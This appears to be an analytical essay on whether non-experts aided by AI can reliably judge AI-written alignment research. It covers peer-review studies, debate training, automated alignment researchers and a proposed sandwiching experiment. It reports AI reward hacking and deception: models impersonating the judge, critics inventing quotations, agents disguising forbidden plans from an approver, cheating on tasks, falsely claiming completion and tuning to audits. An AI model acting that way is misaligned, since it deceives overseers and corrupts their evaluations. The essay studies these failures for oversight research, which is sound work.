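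Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but two that Kim and colleagues tried later weren't clearly better than their predecessors. Kim's team built an automated benchmark that scores AI reviewers on how many of their criticisms are good and how many of the best human criticisms they find. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5 out of 100 and the older Opus 4.5 scored 50.9, while GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

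### When judges prefer the AI's review

Gary King and Steven Worthington (2026) of Harvard reached a much stronger conclusion. They run rapidPeer, which pays academics to review colleagues' drafts before they are submitted to a journal. According to Times Higher Education, they paired each of 134 human reviews, covering 124 papers, with one written by Anthropic's Claude Opus. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged which review in each pair was better, and three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs.

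GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time. The editors preferred it 87% of the time, which would be 26 of 30 verdicts if each editor judged all ten pairs. The judges also rated the AI reviews higher on average in all seven areas they considered, including methods and weaknesses. King said the two of them had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing.

This comparison is demanding in some ways because rapidPeer's reviewers are well paid and the AI judge came from a different developer than the AI reviewer. But Musgrave, an academic who discussed the paper in a newsletter, objects that the judges never saw the papers under review. They could tell whether a review was thorough, specific and well organised, but not whether it was correct. Musgrave also notes that AI judges tend to prefer AI-written text, and that King and Worthington didn't run a test to separate style from substance.

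The objection is serious because the review an editor prefers may not be the more valuable one. Suppose the honesty paper receives two reviews. The first is a page long and covers the framing, sources, statistics and figures, with a suggestion for each. The second is two sentences long and states that the researchers never compared their model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. An editor who hasn't read the paper would probably prefer the first review, even though the second is worth more if that comparison really is missing.

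Kim and colleagues' results give some reason to think that the AI reviews were also good in substance, since specialists who had the papers found most AI criticisms correct and important. But those specialists judged GPT-5.2's reviews to be at least as good as the best human's on only about half the papers, far short of 87% or 100%. The fields and the human reviewers differed, so the gap can't be due entirely to whether the judges saw the paper. A direct test would be to insert false criticisms into some of the AI reviews and see whether editors still preferred them.

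King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop using human reviewers routinely. The author would submit the paper with an AI review and a response to it. The editor would then decide, perhaps with the help of another AI review based on private instructions, and call in a human reviewer only if necessary. This would make the editor an assisted judge, often of work outside their specialty. The author's response would also add something like a debate, because the author knows the paper well and has an incentive to expose bad criticism. But the author has no incentive to mention flaws the AI missed, so the arrangement offers little protection against omissions.

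### Open-ended work beyond peer review

Judges who know a question well can be much stricter than editors who see only a review. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents produce papers on questions that human researchers were already working on, and those researchers rejected the papers. They were unusually well placed to spot the agents' mistakes, but they may also have favoured their own approach. No non-expert judged the papers, so the study can't show whether an assisted non-expert would have rejected them too.

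A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) gave novices AI assistance with practical laboratory work rather than with evaluating research. The assistance produced no significant benefit on the trial's main outcome. Laboratory work and evaluation can require different skills, such as handling a sample without spilling it and noticing that a protocol lacks a control.

A software experiment comes closer to the sandwiching design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) designed a method to help people without technical knowledge specify a website. Such a person might ask for "a recipe-sharing platform" without thinking about how people will log in or who may delete a recipe. An AI breaks the project into a tree of small decisions. At each one, it asks the user to choose between or rank a few options, then adjusts the remaining questions to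 fit the answers. The user can also reply "don't know" or "don't care". At the end, the AI writes a detailed requirements document.

In the main experiment, the language model DeepSeek-R1 simulated the users. The researchers gave it a complete list of requirements for each of 37 websites and told it to behave like a non-expert who wanted that site. Another language model then scored each document by the share of the requirements it met.

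| Model that wrote the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The structured questions helped with all three models, but by very different amounts. Zhou and colleagues' headline improvement of 54% is for Gemini and is measured against free conversation, which did worse than no conversation. Compared with Gemini's document without conversation, the improvement is 19%, and for Claude it is under 4%. Even the best documents missed a third of the requirements, and no expert went through the same process for comparison, although Zhou and colleagues call the results expert-level.

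They also hired one real non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The documents improved as this person answered more questions. Some improvement is to be expected when an AI receives more information, and results from one person can't show how the method would work for others.

Simulated users are a particular problem for a study of oversight because a language model given the full list of requirements can identify the right option whenever it appears, even when told to act like a beginner. Real people may not know what they want until they see it, and may choose an option because it sounds professional.

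The task also differs from judging research in what makes an answer right. A website's requirements are correct if they match what the user wants, so even a non-expert has some authority over them. A software engineer's wishes have no bearing on whether a training method makes a model more honest. The format could still be useful in a review if an assistant broke a paper into small questions and the laboratory sent any that the engineer answered with "don't know" to a specialist. This would depend on the engineer recognising what they don't know, which the particle-physics example suggests is hard when the missing knowledge is about a field's customs.

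## What changes when AI writes the research and the judge's verdict is its reward?

In the reviewing trials, the papers were finished before anyone judged them, and no model was trained on the verdicts. If a laboratory instead rewarded an AI for writing research that assisted non-experts approve, the AI would learn to make fewer of the errors they catch, but the reward would not discourage the errors they miss. Judges who were accurate on a fixed set of papers may therefore become less accurate once training begins, even if they are just as careful.

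In experiments with AI judges, the judges' approval kept rising while the answers got worse. Training a critic alongside the model largely prevented this on mathematics problems, as long as the researchers limited how much the critic could write. No published experiment appears to have used assisted non-experts' verdicts on research as the reward.

### When the errors change but the judge does not

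Suppose an AI system writes 100 papers, of which 40 contain a fatal flaw. In 20 of these, test questions also appear in the training data, and an assisted software engineer catches 90% of such cases. The other 20 lack a necessary control, and the engineer catches only 10%. The engineer never rejects a sound paper. Training on the engineer's approval then puts an end to the contaminated data, which could happen in two ways:

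| Situation | Sound papers | Contaminated data | Missing control | Approved | Flaws caught | Flawed share of approved papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 50% | 25% |
| The model learns to keep its data clean | 80 | 0 | 20 | 98 | 10% | 18% |
| The model learns to make the less visible mistake instead | 60 | 0 | 40 | 96 | 10% | 38% |

If the model learns to keep its data clean, the research improves, even though the engineer now catches a tenth of the flaws instead of half. If it swaps one flaw for the other, more than a third of the approved papers are wrong. The approval rate is almost the same in both cases, and a laboratory that sees only approvals can't tell which has happened, so an experiment on training has to check the research itself as well as the judge.

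### People judging answers after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train one small language model to answer QuALITY reading questions and another to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators saw the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

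The reward in each case was an automatic stand-in for human approval. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar questions, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two AI answers. Programs earned the reward if they passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

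| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change. The reading model had become better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. Wrong programs had become harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote.

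Researchers often judge an AI reviewer by whether it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The reward for programming did well by that standard. Its correlation with a person's verdict was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people. But people's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness, so many programs could look right and still be wrong. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward instead, the answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

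These figures are now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that this is only partial evidence against the findings, and they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The table is therefore poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF. It also provides little evidence about assisted judges, because the evaluators had no AI help.

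### Debaters and consultants in 2024

An opponent might help if training makes one-sided arguments more misleading. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, either to win debates or to persuade a judge as lone consultants. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model they had trained to predict human judges' verdicts. It couldn't read the QuALITY stories, only the quotations the debaters or consultants revealed.

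Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, although the debaters were rewarded only for winning. Consultancy training had no clear effect on accuracy, but the consultants became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards.

A judge's accuracy can stay flat even as the judge becomes more likely to accept wrong answers. The consultant defended the right answer half the time, and the judge's accuracy averaged 68%. If accuracy stayed at 68% throughout, the judge must have accepted about 54% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones at the start, and 68% and 32% at the end. The judge would then have become nearly twice as likely to accept a wrong answer, but its accuracy would not have fallen because it would also have accepted more right answers.

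Debaters and consultants also learned different habits. Debaters ended up quoting nearly twice as much of the story. Consultants seemed to quote less, though the trend was barely significant, and almost all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. The debaters' success also carried over much better to a different judge, GPT-4o (the two judges' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants). The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

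Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% with debate and 75% when the judge read side-by-side arguments from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. Most of the benefit came from reading a case for each answer. That is easy to arrange for a reading question with two possible answers, but a research paper doesn't come with a rival paper that defends the opposite conclusion.

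### Debate training in 2026

Google DeepMind's experiments avoid this problem by letting the model choose its own answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is about reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces the human raters of RLHF. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

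In the baseline, the model's reward was the judge's approval of its solution. Approval kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model learned to write passages as if it were the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained one. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered 45% of the difference between the baseline and that 77.3%.

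The gain at the peak is only two points. Keeping accuracy at that peak is more useful, because a laboratory without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions to compare and making the model write numbered steps, but both did worse than the baseline.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote long objections and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words. Even then, it used bold type and capital letters and complained about trivial ambiguities in the problems. With a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. The researchers think debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless someone restricts them. A critic may be able to point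 out an arithmetic mistake in 150 words, but explaining why a paper's control is inadequate could take many more.

In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues say that a dishonest critic is acceptable because they keep only the model's first answer after training and use the critic to make that answer as hard to attack as possible. This reasoning works if the aim is a better AI researcher. But if a laboratory also uses the judge's verdicts to decide which papers to believe, an invented objection could lead it to reject a sound paper.

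According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues also improved accuracy on mathematics, but hacking got worse as the critic learned to make spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training.

It is also unclear how much the critic's training matters. DeepMind's debates with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many responses and keeping the best. They found that a critic helped but that optimising it added little.

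All of these experiments used AI judges. People might make better judges for debate training, based on the finding that gives *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) its title. But each participant in that study judged a single debate, and training needs far more verdicts than people could supply. For this reason, the DeepMind team expects future training to rely on AI judges, with people designing the rules and auditing the results.

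The mathematics problems also have one right answer each. The DeepMind researchers warn that on subjective tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. They call the move to such tasks the most important open question.

### AI researchers scored by benchmarks

Experimenters who have had AI systems do actual alignment research have mostly avoided relying on a judge's opinion of it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a problem in which a strong model has to learn from a much weaker teacher. The teacher stands in for a person supervising a more capable AI. The score runs from 0, if the strong model does only as well as its teacher, to 1, if it does as well as it possibly could.

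Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of refining existing methods, while the AI agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems aren't like this. The agents still found ways around the task. One ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer to each mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

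In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to raise small models' scores on several benchmarks at once. For each kind of misbehaviour, the model trained with the top method also outscored the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

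The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems the researchers proposed ideas for. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upwards.

Chen and colleagues say they chose these problems because public benchmarks already exist for them, human researchers' time limits progress on them, and they are relatively safe to automate. The last reason comes from Bowkis and colleagues' warning about tasks that are hard to supervise. On these problems, a benchmark score determines whether a fix works, so a person's flawed judgement can't let an error through.

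This choice leaves the judging of research untested, because no one had to read a method and decide whether it was good without seeing its score. When people selected and checked the benchmarks, they had already made the fuzzy judgement of whether a deception benchmark measures deception. The choice also excludes misbehaviour that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

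The benchmarks still relied partly on judges. Language models graded the free-form answers in some of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and scored the final behavioural audits. The unseen benchmark and the audits make it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting one grader. This protection seems necessary, because when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

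Some methods also passed despite side effects. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but that check could detect only large losses. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten of the best methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed.

The researchers also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent retrained the same model hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that approved proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method, but these are only the cases that another copy of Claude detected.

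### The argument that approval is not enough

Bowkis and colleagues argue that research without such benchmarks could go badly wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. The argument runs as follows:

1. An automated alignment programme has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not scheming.
2. This requires hard-to-supervise judgements, such as what an honesty test implies about behaviour in deployment.
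3. Training AI researchers on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.
4. AI systems make mistakes unlike those people make, and reviewers may not look for them.
5. Research by copies of one model shares errors, so many results may add up to much less evidence than they seem to.
6. Some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
7. In most sciences, later results expose mistakes. Here, the mistake might come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

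The claim about hard-to-supervise judgements holds only if experts tend to err in the same direction, which is more than disagreeing. Si and colleagues' study offers some evidence that they do, since ratings of AI-written ideas fell sharply after people carried them out. Carlsmith's more favourable view of empirical alignment work counts against the claim. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that splitting a hard judgement into parts would help if people can judge the parts better than the whole, though nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

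The claim about optimising for approval has the best experimental support, because DeepMind's baseline was optimised for an AI judge's approval. The same experiment suggests a limit to the claim, since accuracy rose before it fell. A model can therefore still learn something from a flawed judge, and a critic prevented the later decline.

Another reply is to train AI research agents on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as predicting the results of experiments, and hope that the skill transfers to harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues object that a laboratory can't confirm the transfer without some way to score the harder tasks. An agent that accurately predicts the results of existing honesty tests may be no better at noticing that the tests measure politeness instead of honesty.

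Some unfamiliar mistakes are easy to see. A human reader would probably reject a solution at once if it contained a passage impersonating the judge. Bowkis and colleagues give a more troubling example. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an AI-written test might reveal its purpose in ways no reviewer would think to check. They also report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. They think many current errors of this kind are easy to catch, so their warning is mainly a prediction about harder tasks and more capable systems.

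The point about shared errors is partly arithmetic. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model isn't scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is:

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

If ten papers all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all fail without it, the chance that all ten fail is at least 5%. A judge could assess each paper correctly individually and still be far too confident about the set. None of the question-answering experiments tested this, because each question stood alone.

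Anthropic's agents tend to come up with similar ideas. In the April experiment, they quickly converged unless each received a different starting point. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach, which came from the existing literature. Human researchers follow the literature too, and neither experiment measured whether people would have converged less. Varied starting points reduce the problem but can't remove errors that come from the models' shared training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest explicitly mapping the dependencies between results, or having an agent replace a large body of papers with a few new ones that people can check thoroughly.

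There is less evidence that AI research will depend on arguments people can't follow. Anthropic says its researchers can still interpret what the agents did and why, though it warns of a future "alien science" they might not be able to verify. Chen and colleagues' agents had to write a short paper explaining each method before they saw its results, which made the work easier to inspect. Claude Sonnet 5 rated later methods in a run as more complex than earlier ones.

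Debate is meant to help with such arguments. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is simpler to run than prover-estimator debate and has stronger theoretical guarantees, but it too requires a stable argument. Bowkis and colleagues add that someone still has to judge the parts, and that existing protocols have no good way to recombine parts whose errors are related.

The last step, about finding mistakes too late, depends on how much researchers can learn before deployment. They can test methods on weaker models, where a failure does little harm. Chen and colleagues' methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used, but all of those models were far less capable than the agents studying them. In an early trial with a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model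 scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent had spent 60 hours optimising its score on that same audit, so the 65% may partly reflect tuning to the audit rather than better behaviour.

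## What experiment would show whether the results carry over?

In a convincing experiment, non-experts helped by an AI that is sometimes wrong would judge research that specialists can judge reliably. Researchers would score everyone against an answer key that doesn't come from the judges, then repeat the test on research by an AI that had learned to write for those judges' approval. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Reports of machine-learning experiments would be a good subject, because a laboratory can rerun many of the experiments and many software engineers can read the reports without being specialists.

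### What to ask the judges

Published criteria for sandwiching projects require a trustworthy measure of success, a model that outperforms the participants, room to improve on simple methods, and a plausible way to achieve that improvement. For research, the measure of success is the hardest of these to supply.

*Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute's agenda on errors in human supervision, assumes that an AI's output has a quality someone could in theory establish, even if nobody can see it yet. This assumption fits some questions about research better than others, so judges could answer a narrow one: does this report contain a flaw that overturns its main conclusion? They would give a probability and name the faulty or missing step.

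Overall merit would make a poor main outcome. *Into the Unknown* (2026) fixed scoring criteria before scientists read AI-written papers. Automated scoring with those criteria matched the scientists on all 41 judgements of whether a paper had followed the requested direction. Where the criteria covered the scientists' points, agreement was about 80% on major weaknesses but only 69% on scientific quality and impact. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts comparing the same pair of AI-written research reports agreed only 58% of the time.

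The specialists also have to be good at the task. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that experts correctly predicted only about 20% of outcomes in natural-science experiments, close to the average model's accuracy. But they were right about 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable, and 5% on those they considered least predictable. A separate panel could similarly select reports that specialists feel able to judge. This would create a gap for non-experts to close, but it would leave out questions on which specialists share a mistake without noticing it.

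### Where the right verdicts come from

No single answer key covers all the ways in which a report can be wrong.

| Answer key | What it covers | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished experimental results | Whether a method worked or a missing control mattered | Poor execution can sink a good idea, and a judge can guess the result |
| Replications | Whether an effect appears again in new data | A flawed test can give the same wrong answer twice |
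| Errors confirmed by authors | Mistakes that occurred in real papers | It includes only mistakes that someone noticed and the authors admitted |
| Proofs later checked by machine | Whether the conclusion follows from the formal assumptions | The formal statement may differ from the paper's claim, and a true theorem may be unimportant |
| Planted errors | Any flaw that researchers can insert | The flaws may be unlike natural ones or leave traces of editing |

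Confirmed errors are the most natural choice, but they cover little of what makes research hard to judge. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collects 91 errors from 83 papers, all of which the papers' authors had acknowledged. Thirty-seven were in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated figures, and only two concerned the experimental setup, the category that includes missing controls.

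Larger collections are less precise. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with 6,018 withdrawn papers whose authors had reported critical errors. Many of these reports gave no more detail than "some mistakes", and the final dataset had 1,225 cases.

A study also needs sound papers, and publication doesn't guarantee soundness, so a non-expert who rejects a published paper might be right. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 papers from leading machine-learning venues, and human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes they examined. Most were minor, but the checker marked a potentially substantive one in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue.

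Planting errors gives researchers more control. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The researchers then compared these with natural bugs that an earlier reviewer had caught. The natural bugs were easier for people to spot, which makes sense because someone already had. The planted bugs were more severe but less typical of the model's own mistakes.

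The best main answer key is therefore probably a set of flaws planted in unpublished reports, with a smaller set of natural errors as a check. Each project could supply a sound version of its report and a flawed one, and no judge would see both. If judges found the planted flaws but missed the natural ones, their success would be weak evidence that they can evaluate ordinary research.

Missing controls need a different method, because deleting a control from a report doesn't show that the report's conclusion is false. For the paper about training a language model to be more honest, the laboratory could train a second model on ordinary text and withhold the result from the judges. The paper's conclusion would be marked in the answer key as failing if the second model's honesty scores rose just as much, and as holding if they didn't. Judges would get separate credit for noticing the missing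 control, since they couldn't know its result.

Someone also has to check the answer key for errors. Wen and colleagues, who built the test of which machine-learning method performs best, paid annotators a bonus for catching one another's mistakes. Over four rounds of checking, the share of labels they found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

### Why the reports should be unpublished

A model that has read a paper's retraction notice doesn't need to find the error. Son and colleagues reduced this risk by using papers from 2024 onwards, but that start date is too early for models trained on more recent data. Xi and colleagues planted errors in papers posted after January 2025, and warn that a model's later training may include data from after its stated cutoff.

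The effect could be large or negligible, and it is hard to tell which from published papers. The best model in Son and colleagues' 2025 tests found 21% of the errors. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested newer systems on 29 of the proof and equation errors. A single pass by Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55%, and a tool that divided each paper among several AI reviewers found 90%. The 2026 tests used a narrower set of errors and a more flexible grader, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Better models probably explain much of the rise, but the dataset had also been public for about a year.

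Sandwiching requires specialists who outperform the assistant, so an assistant can also be too strong for the experiment. One that finds most errors may still fall short of the specialists, because it can also raise many false alarms. When Jayaram and colleagues offered their tool to authors at two conferences, only 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other called its feedback mostly or entirely factual. Before recruiting anyone, a study should measure both how many errors its assistant finds and how many sound reports it rejects.

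With unpublished reports, judges could search the web without finding the answer. They would still have to agree not to paste the reports into other AI systems.

### Six conditions

The study would compare six conditions, or arms:

1. Non-experts alone.
2. The model alone, which gives the deference baseline.
3. Non-experts with open consultancy, in which the model argues for the verdict it prefers.
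4. Non-experts with a critic, in which the model makes the same case and a second copy challenges it.
5. Experts alone.
6. Experts with whichever form of help worked better in a pilot, which a further group of non-experts would not need to repeat.

The design uses a critic instead of a full debate because a paper rarely has an opposing paper to debate. Both forms of help should start from the same recorded verdict, so that the deference baseline is the same. They should also give judges the same amount of text and time. Otherwise, a critic might appear to help only because its judges had more to read.

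| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Experts alone and non-experts alone | Whether there is a gap to close |
| Assisted and unassisted non-experts | The total effect of help, including deference |
| Assisted non-experts and the model alone | What the person's judgement adds |
| Critic and open consultancy | What opposition adds to one-sided advice |
| Assisted and unassisted experts | Whether the help is useful to people who know the field |
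| Assisted experts and assisted non-experts | What expertise still contributes when both have the AI |

The last comparison matters most for staffing, because assisted non-experts might match today's unaided experts and still be a poor substitute for experts with the same AI. McAleese and colleagues found that programmers working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. People may therefore be most useful for removing false alarms, and specialist knowledge helps with that.

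### Scoring the model's right and wrong verdicts separately

Suppose the model's verdict is right on 75% of reports. Three groups of judges could then produce these results:

| Judges | Model's right verdicts kept | Model's wrong verdicts corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Challenge too much | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Challenge well | 90% | 54% | 81% |

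The first two groups have the same accuracy but need different remedies. AISI's agenda likewise includes the question of whether people rely too much or too little on an AI's help, given how accurate it is.

A judge can correctly reject a flawed report for the wrong reason. Kim and colleagues assess criticisms individually because two reviews can have similar overall scores while raising entirely different points. Judges in this study should therefore get full credit for rejecting a flawed report only if they name the flaw. Specialists could check each answer against the key without knowing which arm it came from, and give credit for any real fatal flaw the researchers had not planted.

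### How many judgements it would take

A gain from 75% to 81% is close to the seven-point improvement from debating COVID-19 claims. For two proportions *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent judgements in each arm is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With 75% and 81%, *n* is about 744.

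Judgements of the same report aren't independent, because some reports are hard for everyone to judge. The intraclass correlation measures how alike these judgements are, from 0 if the report makes no difference to 1 if all its judges succeed or fail together. With four judges per report and a correlation of 0.3, each arm needs 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.9, times as many judgements as it would if they were independent. That comes to about 1,414 judgements per arm, on about 354 reports.

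Using the same reports in every arm would reduce the number of judgements needed. If each report were equally hard in two arms, about 521 judgements in each arm would be enough. If the correlation between reports' difficulty in the two arms were 0.5, each arm would need about 967. But help may change which reports are hard to judge, so planning for 521 before running a pilot would be risky.

If the key were wrong on a random 5% of reports, the apparent gain would shrink and the number needed would rise from 744 to about 1,000. Differences in skill between judges also raise the number, because fifty people making many judgements each provide less information than several hundred people making a few.

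The model's wrong verdicts need the most attention. If the model is wrong on a quarter of reports, only about 354 of the 1,414 judgements concern its mistakes. The study could then reliably detect a difference between arms as small as about 15 percentage points in how often judges correct those mistakes. If the researchers chose reports so that the model was wrong on half of them, the study could detect a difference as small as about 10 points. They would then have to tell judges the model's accuracy on this set and reweight the results to estimate accuracy in ordinary use.

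### Who the judges are, and what they cost

The non-experts should be people a laboratory might employ, such as software engineers who can read code and statistics but have never trained a language model. A short test on separate reports should confirm that they understand the task and score well below the specialists. Before the study begins, researchers should exclude anyone who does too well on this test, instead of removing strong performers afterwards as Bowman and colleagues did.

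Credentials aren't enough to identify experts. The "experts" in *The Alien Space of Science* came from an online platform and had a graduate degree and either verified computer-science expertise or a specialisation in AI. Some of them might count as non-experts in the experiment proposed here. Its specialists should have run and published the kind of experiment they judge, and they should pass the same test.

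McAleese and colleagues' programmers took a median of 50 minutes to review one answer. The five arms with people would need about 7,070 judgements, which would take about 5,900 hours at that pace. About 2,400 of those hours would be experts' time, roughly five times what Kim and colleagues' specialists spent. Using the same reports in every arm could cut the total to around 4,000 hours, if difficulty were correlated at 0.5.

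Producing the reports could take even more time. Si and colleagues' researchers needed 103 hours per idea, and at that rate 354 new projects would take over 36,000 hours. A laboratory could instead use its unpublished experiments, including failed ones, and make several versions of each with different flaws. Judgements of related versions would resemble one another, which would again raise the number needed.

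Flaws would also be more common in the study than in most real work. AISI warns that reviewers who rarely see flaws may struggle to stay attentive. A smaller group of judges should therefore review a long series of reports, of which only one in ten is flawed.

### A rehearsal with weaker models

Before hiring anyone, researchers can run the experiment with a weaker language model as the non-expert, an approach known as artificial sandwiching. This takes hours instead of the weeks needed with people, and it can expose many faults in the design. For example, judges may misunderstand the question, or the critic's arguments may be too long.

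A rehearsal with two models can't replace the human trial. If the models differ only in ability, the weaker one does best by always deferring to the stronger one, so the rehearsal doesn't test oversight. Researchers can address this by giving the stronger model a reason to mislead, for instance by telling it to defend the wrong verdict on some reports. But people misunderstand, tire and trust differently from models, and AISI's agenda calls for small trials with people as well.

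### Widening the gap between judge and model

One result at one level of ability would say little about more capable systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to study the trend. They paired language models of different strengths in four games, with one model as overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight, and rated each role on the Elo scale used in chess:

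Overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

A player rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena. They expect performance in a game to stay flat below some minimum ability, rise steadily above it, and level off when extra ability stops helping. A study that tests only one level of ability could land on either flat part and miss the slope between them.

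General ability affected the games differently. In debates about common misconceptions, judges improved with general ability while debaters' success barely changed. In a game about hidden malicious code, attackers improved faster than inspectors. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for hidden code, even with the best number of intermediate overseers. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. These were simplified games between models that followed prompts, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to research.

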